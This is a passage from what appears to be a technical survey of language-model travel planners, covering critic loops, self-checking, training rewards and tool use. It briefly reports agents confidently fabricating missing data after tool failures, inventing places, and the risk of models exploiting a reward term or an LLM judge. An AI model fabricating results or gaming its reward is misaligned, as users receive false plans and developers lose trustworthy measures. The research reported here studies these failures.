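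A critic also needs the right data. *SBCO* (2026) reports that its best learned checks for travel plans made no errors on properties that depend on only one part of the plan. Its checks of whether places were close together were almost useless, because the data had no field for the distance between them. A map lookup would supply that distance. Some faults also require a new search rather than a rewrite. In one failure described in *VeriTrip* (2026), an agent retrieved a detail that didn't match the constraints and put it in the plan anyway.

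### LLM-Modulo

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed a general version of this loop. The language model suggests plans, external critics check them, and the system returns only those that pass. If the critics are correct, every returned plan meets the constraints they test.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to TravelPlanner. A controller combines the critics' messages into one new prompt, and the loop ends after at most ten rounds. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test with newer models. Both studies used the 180 validation requests in sole-planning mode, which supplies the facts.

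| Model | Final pass rate, one attempt | Final pass rate, LLM-Modulo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

The critics were TravelPlanner's own scoring code, so any plan they approved also passed the benchmark. The final pass rate therefore measures how often the model finds a passing plan within ten rounds. It doesn't show how well the loop would work with critics that a developer wrote without seeing the scoring rules. Gundawar and colleagues partly tested this by having GPT-4-Turbo write the code for eight critics, and the code needed only small corrections to match the originals. But the prompts stated what each critic should check, and for a real service, working that out is harder than writing the code.

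Most requests still failed, partly because the model had to find a replacement itself. For a trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach, GPT-4o-mini chose a room whose minimum stay was longer than the visit. The message identified the broken rule but didn't list a suitable room. When Gundawar and colleagues deleted rejected rooms from the list of options, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed.

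They also varied the feedback given to GPT-4o-mini in a calendar task. The model scored lower when told only that a time didn't work than when also told why, but reporting just the first problem worked about as well as reporting all of them.

### Mind Evolution

A loop that revises a single draft can get stuck on a bad one. Mind Evolution, which Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*, developed at Google DeepMind, works on many drafts at once:

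1. The model writes a set of drafts.
2. A program scores each draft by the constraints it breaks and lists the faults in words. A perfect plan scores zero, and every fault lowers the score.
3. The algorithm picks up to five drafts at random as parents, favouring those with better scores.
4. The model first analyses the parents' faults in the role of a critic, then writes a new plan in the role of an author.
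5. The new plans join the set, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for up to ten generations.

The algorithm keeps four sets of drafts, called islands, so that one early success doesn't make all the drafts alike. It copies good plans from one island to the next and periodically replaces the two weakest islands. The default settings allow ten generations, four islands, five conversations per island and four drafts per conversation, or $10 \times 4 \times 5 \times 4 = 800$ drafts in total.

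The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on the validation requests in sole-planning mode. Calls and costs are averages per request, with costs based on October 2024 prices.

| Method | Final pass rate | Model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6% | 1 | $0.001 |
| Up to 800 independent drafts | 55.6% | 472 | $0.47 |
| Ten drafts, each revised for up to 80 turns | 82.8% | 280 | $2.75 |
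| Mind Evolution | 95.6% | 174 | $0.29 |

The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro solved all eight remaining requests, with an average of 257 calls per request. On the 1,000 test requests, Flash alone solved 95.2%, and the two models together solved 99.9%.

Mind Evolution also used the benchmark's checker. Lee and colleagues adapted TravelPlanner's scoring code to return a graded score and an explanation of each fault. The constraints in the test requests come only as text, so Gemini 1.5 Flash extracted them first.

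The checker's messages also give the model the commonsense rules that the request leaves out. Lee and colleagues suggest that independent drafts did so badly because they were written without this feedback. In a version that didn't use the model to choose replacements for the weakest islands, adding the written feedback raised the pass rate from 76.1% to 91.1%. The results show that a cheap model can find a valid plan when a program can recognise one and report what is wrong with the others, but not that the model can judge by itself whether a trip is sensible.

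Checking that a plan is valid may not show whether it is the best one. In NATURAL PLAN's meeting task, the search had to run to its limit because nothing indicated when a plan included as many friends as possible. The search averaged 406 calls and solved 85.0% of the validation problems.

### Models that check their own plans

Asking the model to criticise its own draft avoids the work of writing a checker. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this with GPT-4 in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), using puzzles whose answers code can verify. GPT-4 had to colour points so that connected ones differed (graph colouring), write an expression that combines four numbers to make 24 (Game of 24), or find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks (Blocksworld). They ran 100 problems of each type, with up to 15 rounds of criticism and revision.

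| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | External checker reports the first error | Same prompt each time, checker picks a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |

Self-checking hurt graph colouring because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it marked 113 of 118 correct colourings as wrong. In the loop, each mistaken rejection makes the model replace a correct answer, often with a worse one. In the last column, the model tried again without any feedback, yet this achieved much of the improvement. For these puzzles, a reliable decision about when to stop often helped more than advice on how to revise.

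A newer study, *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), qualifies that result. Without an external checker, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. The prompt gave the rules of the puzzle and told the model to go through the plan one action at a time, checking whether the rules allowed each action and working out the resulting state. Taking the majority verdict of five such checks gave results close to those with a perfect checker.

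The method was less effective on harder problems and with a weaker model. On a large delivery puzzle, Gemini's score rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%, and the smaller Gemma 2 27B didn't improve on Blocksworld. Self-checking had already helped GPT-4 on Blocksworld but on no other puzzle in the table, so the better prompt may not make self-checking work on the others.

Neither study covers travel. In the 2024 test of NATURAL PLAN, asking models to correct their own trip plans lowered their scores, but a more structured check might do better. For example, the model could write down the arrival time, the required buffer and the next departure for each connection before judging whether the connection works.

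### Checking during planning

A critic that checks only finished drafts may not catch overspending on day 1 of a trip until the agent has planned through day 7. Two designs from 2026 check each choice as the agent makes it.

*HiMAP-Travel* (Bui, Li and Liu, 2026) divides a trip among agents that plan different days in parallel. A coordinator assigns each day a city and a suggested budget. A shared monitor, which is ordinary code, records the money spent, the venues used and the mode of transport between cities. The monitor rejects any new item that would break the total budget, repeat a venue or mix incompatible transport. Only one agent can update the record at a time, so two agents can't both spend the last $100.

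If an agent can't complete the plan for its day, it reports the reason and the shortfall, and the coordinator divides the trip differently. Suppose one agent plans the morning of a day trip and commits $225. The evening agent then needs $215, but only $200 remains. The train home would fit the budget but miss the deadline, so the agent reports that it is $15 short. The coordinator can then lower the morning agent's allowance, so that agent chooses the morning train and the whole trip costs $420.

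The *State-Centric Decision Process*, by Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues (2026), turns the plan into a list of conditions, such as "the outbound transport is chosen". The agent acts to make the next condition true, and a validator checks the result. The agent moves on only if the result passes. After three failures, the system revises the rest of the list. A three-day trip in TravelPlanner has 11 conditions and a seven-day trip has 23.

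The table compares both designs with two others on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests. All four search for the facts with tools.

| System | Base model | Checks | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | None | 7.2% |
| ATLAS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A model checks complete drafts | 44.4% |
| HiMAP-Travel | Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | Code checks budget, venues and transport | 52.8% |
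| State-Centric Decision Process | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Code checks every scored constraint | 61.7% |
| State-Centric Decision Process | GPT-4o | Code checks every scored constraint | 65.6% |

HiMAP-Travel scored almost the same, 52.65%, on the 1,000 test requests. Without the monitor, its validation score fell to 43.2%. The monitor doesn't check routes, times or cuisines, so the model has to get those right itself. Training probably accounts for much of the score. In *CARL*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the same base model to give constraints more weight. It reached 56.1% with no external checker, although in the easier sole-planning mode.

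Parallel planning also saves time. On seven-day trips, HiMAP-Travel took 72 seconds and a similarly trained agent that planned the days in order took 190, though HiMAP-Travel used about 15% more tokens.

Before each choice in the State-Centric Decision Process, code removes every option that breaks a constraint the benchmark will score, then lists up to 30 of the rest, cheapest first. Any option the model picks therefore passes. Jeong and colleagues describe this filter openly, and it would be sensible in a real product, but it means that the score is little evidence of the model's own ability to plan.

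Plans can still fail because a series of valid choices can lead to a dead end, and this system can't undo a certified choice. In the day trip, for example, an agent that has committed to the morning taxi can no longer get the traveller home on time within the budget. HiMAP-Travel can restore an earlier state and try a different division of the budget.

### Replanning after a disruption

A plan that passed every check can fail when an airline cancels a flight. If the old plan is $P$ and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of plans that are still valid, the ideal repair is

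$$P^* \in \arg\min_{X \in \mathcal{F}} d(P, X)$$

where $d(P, X)$ counts the arrangements that change. Validity comes first, because keeping most of an unusable plan helps nobody.

Suppose Back 2 is no longer available, and a new search finds a flight that leaves B at 19:15, lands in A at 19:30 and costs $160. Three combinations of rides now satisfy every condition. One keeps the morning train and the taxi home, one changes the ride home and one changes both rides. A solver that looks only for a valid plan may return any of them.

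In a test of 500 disrupted itineraries, Yuan and colleagues' repair program preserved more of the original plan than a full replan did, which they attribute to its replacing the smallest part it can. The program represents the trip as tasks divided into smaller tasks, and replaces the smallest task containing the step that no longer works. If that fails, it tries a larger task. Successful repairs changed one arrangement on average, compared with about 6.6 for the solver. The program made no calls to a language model.

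They also tested language models that edited the itinerary directly by adding, replacing or deleting items. The models kept about 92% of the arrangements when they succeeded, but handled only 67.0% to 88.6% of cases correctly, depending on the model. Their edits could be too narrow, since a replacement flight may arrive too late for an otherwise unaffected activity.

Full replanning with Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded most often on a separate set of 200 itineraries with two or three simultaneous disruptions. A planner could therefore try a small repair first and replan the whole trip only if that fails. These tests cover unavailable flights, hotels and attractions, but not price changes or disruptions that happen one after another.

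The dependencies between lookups indicate what to check again:

| Change | Keep if still valid | Look up again |
|---|---|---|
| An airline cancels the return flight | Outbound flight, hotel and earlier activities | Return flights, then the rides to and from the airport at the new times |
| A fare rises before booking | All times and rides | The current fare and alternatives, if the new total exceeds the budget |
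| A museum closes | Flights and hotel | Other places open at that time, then the rides to and from the replacement |
| A meeting moves | Hotel and activities on other days | The calendar, rides at the new times and any flight that no longer fits |

If Back 2 is still on sale but its fare rises by $10, for instance, the valid day trip costs $430. No ride time has changed, so the planner needs to search only for other fares. If there are none, it should ask the user for another $5 before dropping a requirement. The prices of tickets she has already bought can't rise, but replacing those tickets may add a cancellation fee to the cost of the new plan.

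## Training a model to plan with tools

Critic loops improve a plan by calling the model many times for each request. A developer can instead train a small model to get the plan right more often on its first attempt, so that most of the computation happens before anyone uses it. Qu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 219 free-form requests from Trip.com users. They used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output). An LLM-Modulo loop raised the share of plans that passed checks of format and accuracy from 39.7% to 50.2%, but nearly quadrupled the time per request, to 40 seconds. Training raised the share to 88.3%, with each request taking under 10 seconds.

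Developers use two main kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to reproduce example runs. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

### The STAR pipeline

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, used both kinds to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for TravelPlanner. They call their pipeline STAR, for synthesis, training and reinforcement. Their agents work in two-stage mode, so they have to find flights, rooms and restaurants themselves.

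TravelPlanner's training set has only 45 requests, so Wu and colleagues generated more than 10,000 new ones. A program picked an origin, a destination, dates and constraints, and confirmed from the database that a feasible trip existed. A language model then wrote the request in ordinary words. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking succeeded 21.9% of the time on a sample of 200 new requests and 21.1% of the time on the official validation requests, so the new requests seem about as difficult as the originals.

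The same large model then attempted 5,000 of these requests. Wu and colleagues kept the 1,198 runs that satisfied every constraint and followed the required format, and fine-tuned the small models on them. These runs averaged 9.2 tool calls, and only 198 answered hard requests. The team kept this fine-tuning stage small so that the models would still try different approaches during reinforcement learning.

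That last stage used 1,000 other requests: 400 easy, 300 medium and 300 hard. The model went through them five times and made eight attempts at each request on every pass, or about 40,000 attempts in all. For the 7B model, this took roughly 23 hours on 16 graphics processors. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same request. If attempt $i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, its advantage is

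$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_8)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct plan earns 1 and any other plan earns 0. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail, they score the same, so the model learns nothing from the request.

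This helps explain why the mix of requests matters. When Wu and colleagues trained the 3B model on 1,000 hard requests, it passed only 25.9% of the test, compared with 45.3% after training on easy requests and 49.9% after training on the mixture. Doubling the mixture to 2,000 requests raised the score only to 50.8%.

### Four rewards for the same plan

Wu and colleagues compared four rewards that apply TravelPlanner's pass rates to a single plan. Let $c$ and $h$ be the shares of commonsense and hard constraints that the plan meets. $C$ is 1 if the plan meets all the commonsense constraints, $H$ is 1 if it meets all the hard constraints, and $S$ is 1 if it meets both sets. Otherwise, each is 0. A run with a format error earned 0 under all four rewards.

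| Reward | Formula | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SUM | $c + h + C + H + S$ | 5 |
| MACRO | $C + H + S$ | 3 |
| SUCCESS | $S$ | 1 |
| CURRICULUM | SUM for two passes, MACRO for two, SUCCESS for the last | 5, then 3, then 1 |

Take a request with four hard constraints, one of which is the budget. A plan meets all eight commonsense constraints and three of the hard ones but costs $15 too much. Then $c = 1$, $h = 0.75$, $C = 1$, $H = 0$ and $S = 0$:

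- SUM gives $1 + 0.75 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2.75$.
- MACRO gives $1 + 0 + 0 = 1$.
- SUCCESS gives 0.
- CURRICULUM gives 2.75 during the first two passes, 1 during the next two and 0 during the last.

If the plan also breaks the rule on pets, SUM falls to 2.5 while the MACRO and SUCCESS rewards stay the same. SUM therefore rewards the model for fixing one fault even if another remains. None of the four rewards distinguishes an overrun of $15 from one of $1,500.

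Partial credit can also reward the wrong habit. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which used the same kinds of reward earlier, points out that the ideal planner is the same under all of them. But a weak model may be capable only of imperfect habits, and the rewards can rank these differently. Suppose one habit always produces the plan that is $15 over budget, while another produces a perfect plan 40% of the time and an unusable one worth 0 otherwise. The first habit earns more under SUM (2.75 against an average of 2.0), but the second earns more under SUCCESS (an average of 0.4 against 0).

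### Results on TravelPlanner

The table gives final pass rates on the 1,000 test requests.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | SUM | MACRO | SUCCESS | CURRICULUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.0% | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3B | 0.0% | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7B | 0.1% | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Reinforcement learning more than tripled the 7B model's fine-tuned score. Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model without this training, passed 11.8%.

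Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need the staged reward and larger ones do better with SUM. The evidence for this is thin, because the gaps between rewards are small and the paper reports only one figure per setting. When Zhu and colleagues trained five copies of a 32B model with each reward, the 95% confidence intervals extended 7 to 14 percentage points either side of the average. The effect of model size is much clearer.

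A model also needs some early successes to learn from. In Zhu and colleagues' study, an 8B model trained with the success-only reward collapsed in all five runs and delivered no plans, while the same model reached 39.9% with the dense reward. STAR's 1.5B model reached 33.8% with the success-only reward, probably because fine-tuning, which Zhu and colleagues skipped, had already taught it to produce a correct plan occasionally. After longer training with the dense reward, Zhu and colleagues' 8B and 32B models reached 56.4% and 56.9%, so the larger model was barely better despite its higher cost.

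The choice of algorithm mattered most for the smallest model. ARPO, which branches into extra attempts at points where the model is uncertain, raised the 1.5B model's score with the MACRO reward from 30.1% to 37.5%. It lowered the 7B model's score with SUM from 62.8% to 58.3% and used about 50% more computing time.

Even the best model, the 7B, met users' specific requirements less often than the general rules. It satisfied every commonsense constraint in 87.4% of its plans, but every hard constraint in only 66.5%. A model can learn the commonsense constraints in training because they are the same for every request, whereas hard constraints such as budgets and room rules change each time. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their models first stopped repeating the same tool calls, then produced well-formed plans without making all the necessary lookups. Late in training, the 8B model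 still invented places and went over budget, while the 32B model's remaining problems were mainly costs and unsuitable lodging, such as rooms with too long a minimum stay.

### Training with tools that fail

Unlike sandbox tools, live services sometimes fail to respond, so Wu and colleagues made tool calls fail at random while training the 3B model with the MACRO reward. A failed call returned only a message that the tool was not available. In tests with working tools, the model's success rate changed little when up to 5% of training calls had failed. It dropped clearly at 10%, where training was also slower and less stable.

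Small failure rates add up over a long run. If a run makes nine tool calls that each have an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%$. At a 10% failure rate, it is $1 - 0.9^9 \approx 61\%$. A sensible run can then earn a low reward just because the hotel search went down, so the reward becomes a less reliable measure of the model's choices.

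The experiment shows how failures affect training but doesn't show how the finished agent copes with them. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) comes closer to that question. It compares fine-tuned models with models trained by reinforcement learning, and repeats its sandbox tests with a real driving-distance service. When a tool's reply redirected the agent to a different value or tool, the reinforcement-learning model adapted, while the fine-tuned one tended to continue as before. Both did worse after empty replies, and neither was good at stopping after a fatal error.

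Continuing after a tool fails is dangerous because the agent may invent the missing information. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents with file, database and web tools. The agents recovered correctly in only 19% to 68% of cases, and 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication.

Developers can directly train a model to recover from tool failures. *PALADIN* (2025) inserts failures into example runs and has GPT-5 write the steps that should follow, so the model sees how to recover as well as the error. Simply penalizing errors is riskier. The reward in *Behavior2Trip* (2026) subtracts 1 if any tool reply in a run contains an error message. This discourages badly formed calls, but it would also penalize a correct call to a service that was down. It would miss a reply that is plausible but wrong, which *AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists among the failures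 found in production systems.

### Transfer to other tasks

If training taught the models general skill with tools, it should also help them with tasks other than travel planning. Wu and colleagues tested their models on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search as the only tool. The training pipeline included no such questions. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned | SUM | MACRO | SUCCESS | CURRICULUM |
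|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 8.6% | 11.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| 3B | 13.4% | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 35.0% |
| 7B | 18.1% | 41.9% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% |

At every size, the best of these models beat Search-R1, a system trained specifically to answer questions by searching, which scored 25.0%, 32.5% and 38.5%. But almost all of the 7B model's gain came from the 1,198 example runs. Reinforcement learning with SUM, the reward that gave it the highest travel score, then lowered its question-answering score by more than five points. Part of the gain from the example runs may come from formatting, since an answer without the required tags counted as wrong.

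Zhu and colleagues tested whether the training transferred to tasks closer to travel. After 2,000 training steps, their 32B model improved on all three NATURAL PLAN tasks, including a rise from 11.3% to 19.5% on trips. Their 8B model, after 3,000 steps, improved slightly on meetings but fell from 12.9% to 10.7% on trips and from 22.7% to 20.1% on calendars. Too much training in one sandbox can apparently weaken related skills.

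### Rewarding attention to constraints

The rewards so far depend only on the finished plan. CARL, the method of Qi and colleagues, adds a reward for taking the constraints into account while writing it. The training code gives the model the request $x$ and also a copy, $x_{\setminus C}$, with the constraints removed. It then measures how much the removal changes the probabilities that the model assigns to its plan $y$:

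$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x_{\setminus C})\big]$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a valid plan and 0 otherwise, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The second term is small if the model would have written the same plan without knowing that the travellers have a dog. Unlike $R_{\text{task}}$, this term can give the model something to learn from even when every attempt fails.

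Qwen3-8B scored 56.1% on TravelPlanner in sole-planning mode after CARL training on 45 requests, compared with 2.2% before training and 45.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. This score is not comparable with STAR's 62.8%, because CARL's model received all the facts and answered only the 180 validation requests. On a block-stacking puzzle, CARL's extra term made training about 10% slower, but CARL also beat ordinary training with twice as many attempts per problem.

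Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on TravelPlanner's reference plans brought its score to only 8.3%. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because the references contain no reasoning and each shows just one of many valid plans. STAR's example runs included both reasoning and tool calls.

The new term can be exploited, because a model can increase the difference by reacting to the constraints in any way, even wrongly, and the difference has no upper limit. Qi and colleagues therefore kept $\alpha$ at 0.001 and penalised large departures from the original model, and training stayed stable. On the block puzzle, raising $\alpha$ to 0.01 reduced accuracy to far below that of ordinary training.

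### Turning plan quality into a reward

A valid itinerary can still be a poor one, with rushed days or long detours. TripScore, the benchmark of Qu and colleagues, combines validity and quality in one number. It also supplies all the facts, as in sole-planning mode. A plan that fails the format and accuracy checks scores −3, and one that passes those but breaks a commonsense rule scores 0. Only a plan that passes both sets earns credit for quality:

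$$R = 2 + w_3\,Q_{\text{soft}} + w_4\,Q_{\text{pref}}$$

$Q_{\text{soft}}$ is a weighted average of scores for qualities such as pace and the grouping of nearby sights, and $Q_{\text{pref}}$ covers the user's preferences. The checks are ordered so that an impossible trip cannot outscore a feasible one, even if the impossible trip is more appealing.

To set the weights, Qu and colleagues had 203 travel experts compare 1,468 pairs of plans. The resulting score agreed with the experts' majority choice 60.75% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other 71.69% of the time, so their preferences are an imprecise standard for the score to match.

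During training, Qu and colleagues left out the parts of the score that rely on a language model as judge. One reason was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. A model might learn to use phrases that the judge scores highly instead of planning better trips. As a result, training gave no direct reward for including famous landmarks or fulfilling an unusual request. *DeepTravel* (2025), by contrast, treats travel planning as a task with no single correct answer and uses a language model to judge individual steps.

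On the 219 real requests, the published rates imply that Qwen3-8B's share of plans passing both sets of checks rose from about 22% to 64% with fine-tuning and 68% with reinforcement learning. The average score of the plans that passed changed little, from 3.61 before training to 3.46 after fine-tuning and 3.53 after reinforcement learning. Training mostly increased the number of valid plans rather than their quality, although the untrained model's few valid plans may have come from easier requests. The trained 14B model averaged 2.20 over all its plans, compared with 1.61 for GPT-4o in a single attempt. GPT-4o with critics averaged 2.69 but took more than four times as long.

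### Learning the task or the checker

STAR uses the same rules to reward the model during training and to grade it afterwards. The test requests are new, but they use the same database and types of constraint as the training requests. This is a fair way to measure whether a model can learn the sandbox, and the 62.8% result is strong evidence that a small model can. But the model is never rewarded for anything the rules don't check. For instance, TravelPlanner doesn't test whether a traveller has time to get from the airport to a meeting, so training on it doesn't reward a model for leaving an hour for the ride.

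The best evidence of how well such skill transfers comes from Qi and colleagues, who tested their TravelPlanner-trained model on TripCraft, a benchmark built on real data that adds public transport timetables and event dates. The model met every commonsense constraint in 81.7% of its plans on TravelPlanner but in only 2.9% on TripCraft's three-day trips, where just 1.1% of its plans passed every check. Some skill did carry over, since training raised the share of plans that met all the hard constraints from 14.8% to 25.7%.

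A developer can check for the same problem before release by leaving one rule out of the reward and using it only in the final test. If a planner trained without a transfer check still schedules meetings twenty minutes after landing, the developer needs to add that check to the reward or run it on every finished plan. The trained 7B model is convenient for trying this because anyone can download it from the *Agent-STAR-RL-7B* page on Hugging Face and run it locally.

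## Whether access to tools makes plans better

Training can teach a model to use its tools better, but it doesn't show how much the tools contribute to a plan. Published comparisons often don't separate three questions: whether a model plans better with data than without it, whether data an agent gathers is as good as data supplied to it, and whether better data is enough to produce a good plan.

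A little notation keeps the questions apart. For one model and one set of requests, let $P_0$ be the final pass rate when the model plans from memory, $P_g$ the rate when it gathers data with tools, and $P_s$ the rate when researchers supply the data. Then:

- $P_g - P_0$ is what the model gains from having tools.
- $P_s - P_g$ is what it loses by having to gather the data itself.
- $1 - P_s$ is the share of requests it fails even with complete data.

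Suppose the Chicago traveller's planner books flight B, which lands after her meeting has begun. If the planner never looked up any flights, access to a flight search tool would help. If it searched but missed flight A, which arrives on time, a complete list would help. If it found both flights and picked B because it was cheaper, more data would not help.

In 2024, GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of TravelPlanner's test requests when it had to gather the travel data with tools (two-stage mode) and 4.4% when it was given the data (sole-planning mode). Supplying the data raised the pass rate by 3.8 percentage points, but the model still failed 95.6% of requests. Xie and colleagues didn't test models without any data, so the pass rate in that case is unknown. It would probably have been close to zero, because a model can't know the sandbox's randomised data from memory.

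### Planning with data and without it

*When AI Tells the Truth?*, a 2025 preprint, offers the most direct comparison of whole plans. It covers 371 scenarios that differ in location, trip length and mode of transport. One agent used only a language model, a second could also search the web, and a third used map services. According to the abstract, up-to-date outside data, especially from Google Maps, almost eliminated invented details and unrealistic timing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 with maps had the best overall results.

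The five metrics cover realistic timing, fit with the traveller's preferences, invented details and use of computing resources. A map service should help most with timing and invented details, since it returns travel times and confirms that places exist. If the evaluation also uses Google Maps as its reference, an agent that reads the same service has a built-in advantage. The evaluation would still be a fair test of grounding, but a poor guide to whether the agent can keep to a budget. The abstract gives no figures for the improvement, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

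Preference scores need particular care because a plan can suit a traveller perfectly and still be made up. Nimasha and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well plans matched a user's profile, and told it to ignore dates, budgets and whether the transport was valid. Their prompt includes an example in which the user requests a trip in March 2022, and a plan dated 2023 with a flight numbered F0123456 is rated 5 out of 5.

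*Iti-Validator* (2025) gives an idea of how badly models time trips without flight data. Several models each wrote 100 itineraries for trips with four, five and six destinations. Every itinerary by LLaMA2-7B, an old, small model, had impossible or unreasonable timing. Gemini did better, but 48% of its four-city itineraries were invalid. Gemini and GPT-4o-mini often left far too little time for a flight, and in other cases a model left several days for a flight that takes less than a day. A rule-based program then fixed every timing conflict it detected.

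An experiment in *VeriTrip* comes closer to a controlled test of one tool, image search. Some requests show a cropped photo of a place instead of naming it, and the agent has to plan a trip that includes that place. In the first condition, the agent could search web documents only by text. The second added image search. The third replaced the photo with the correct name. The table gives the share of plans that passed every check, such as those on budget and the order of events.

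| Model | Photo, no image search | Photo and image search | Name supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.88% | 1.42% | 9.46% |
| GPT-4o | 1.25% | 5.56% | 13.16% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 10.83% | 14.12% | 32.89% |

Image search helped all three models slightly. In one failed run without it, Qwen-VL-Max recognised a bronze artefact in a photo but couldn't connect it to a particular place in Changsha. It kept reasoning without making a usable search until it reached the step limit. These pass rates exclude the benchmark's separate fact check, and the sample budget check accepts plans that cost up to 1.5 times the limit.

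Two other benchmarks support the value of tools less directly. *GroupTravelBench* reports that its agents made 22.5 calls per task on average, and presents this as confirmation that models can't produce valid plans from memory alone. But the call count shows only that agents used their tools, and testing whether they needed them would require running the same tasks with the tools switched off. *COMPASS* (2025), which tests whether agents can find the best trip within a user's limits, identifies failure to use tools as a main reason for invalid itineraries. In a sandbox this is partly true by design, because the facts that count as correct are in the database.

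Tools clearly help planners get their facts right, but there is much less evidence that they raise the share of plans that meet every constraint. The VeriTrip experiment, which measured this most directly, tested a single tool and found gains of only 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points.

### Gathered data and supplied data

TravelPlanner shows where GPT-4-Turbo scored lower when it had to gather its own data. Each range in the table gives the lowest and highest pass rates across easy, medium and hard test requests.

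| Constraint | Gathered by the agent | Supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Within sandbox | 31.2–37.4% | 71.5–79.3% |
| Complete information | 52.9–58.0% | 94.5–96.4% |
| Within current city | 67.3–69.3% | 80.8–89.1% |
| Reasonable city route | 44.5–54.9% | 99.1–99.7% |
| Diverse restaurants | 81.4–86.8% | 87.8–91.1% |
| Diverse attractions | 90.4–94.3% | 100% |
| Non-conflicting transport | 70.1–83.1% | 56.5–87.5% |
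| Minimum nights | 46.2–51.1% | 28.8–37.4% |
| Budget | 4.4–10.1% | 25.1–37.4% |
| Room rule | 5.6–11.3% | 31.5–43.6% |
| Room type | 12.4–13.8% | 45.7–56.7% |
| Cuisine | 10.8–11.4% | 46.7–57.5% |
| Transport (hard requests only) | 18.6% | 77.5% |
| All constraints | 0.3–1.1% | 2.2–8.0% |

About a third of the plans used only information from the database when the agent gathered the facts, compared with about three quarters when the researchers supplied them. Missing lookups explain much of the gap. GPT-4-Turbo saved too few flight searches to its notebook on shorter trips as well as on seven-day ones. It saved an average of 0.7 of the two searches the reference plans needed on three-day trips, and 1.2 of three on five-day trips. It did much better with lodging, saving 2.5 of three searches on the longest trips. The agent may have run some searches without saving them, but these would have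 helped little because it wrote the plan from the notebook.

The fall from 4.4% to 0.6% compares plans made from a complete set of data with plans made from whatever the agent managed to collect. Because the model had data in both modes, the fall doesn't show that tools make plans worse. Only a comparison with a model that had no data could show that. The destination cities were also fixed in sole-planning mode, which accounts for some of the gap and probably explains why over 99% of those plans had a reasonable route.

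The scores are also out of date. In *ATLAS*, a plain ReAct agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro gathered its own data and passed 19.5% of the same 1,000 test requests, more than four times the rate GPT-4-Turbo achieved when it was given the data.

Nimasha and colleagues evaluated GPT-4o in both modes in 2026, but their tables don't report the modes separately or give the number of requests. Their baseline passes 25%, 20% or 10% of requests, depending on the table. The first two tables give it identical scores on every other measure they share, so the difference in its final pass rate is hard to explain. The study's main result is that a loop that scored each draft and corrected its faults raised the final pass rate from 20% to 45%, with all other settings unchanged. This is evidence that checking plans helps, but it doesn't show whether access to tools helps.

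*MapEval* (Dihan, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) offers a clearer comparison because it tests models on the same 300 multiple-choice questions in two ways. The model either received a text with the relevant map data or, as a ReAct agent, had to fetch the data from a stored copy of Google Maps. Sixty-seven of the questions are about trips, such as scheduling an afternoon with three hours at the Metropolitan Museum of Art, a half-hour coffee break nearby and an hour in Central Park.

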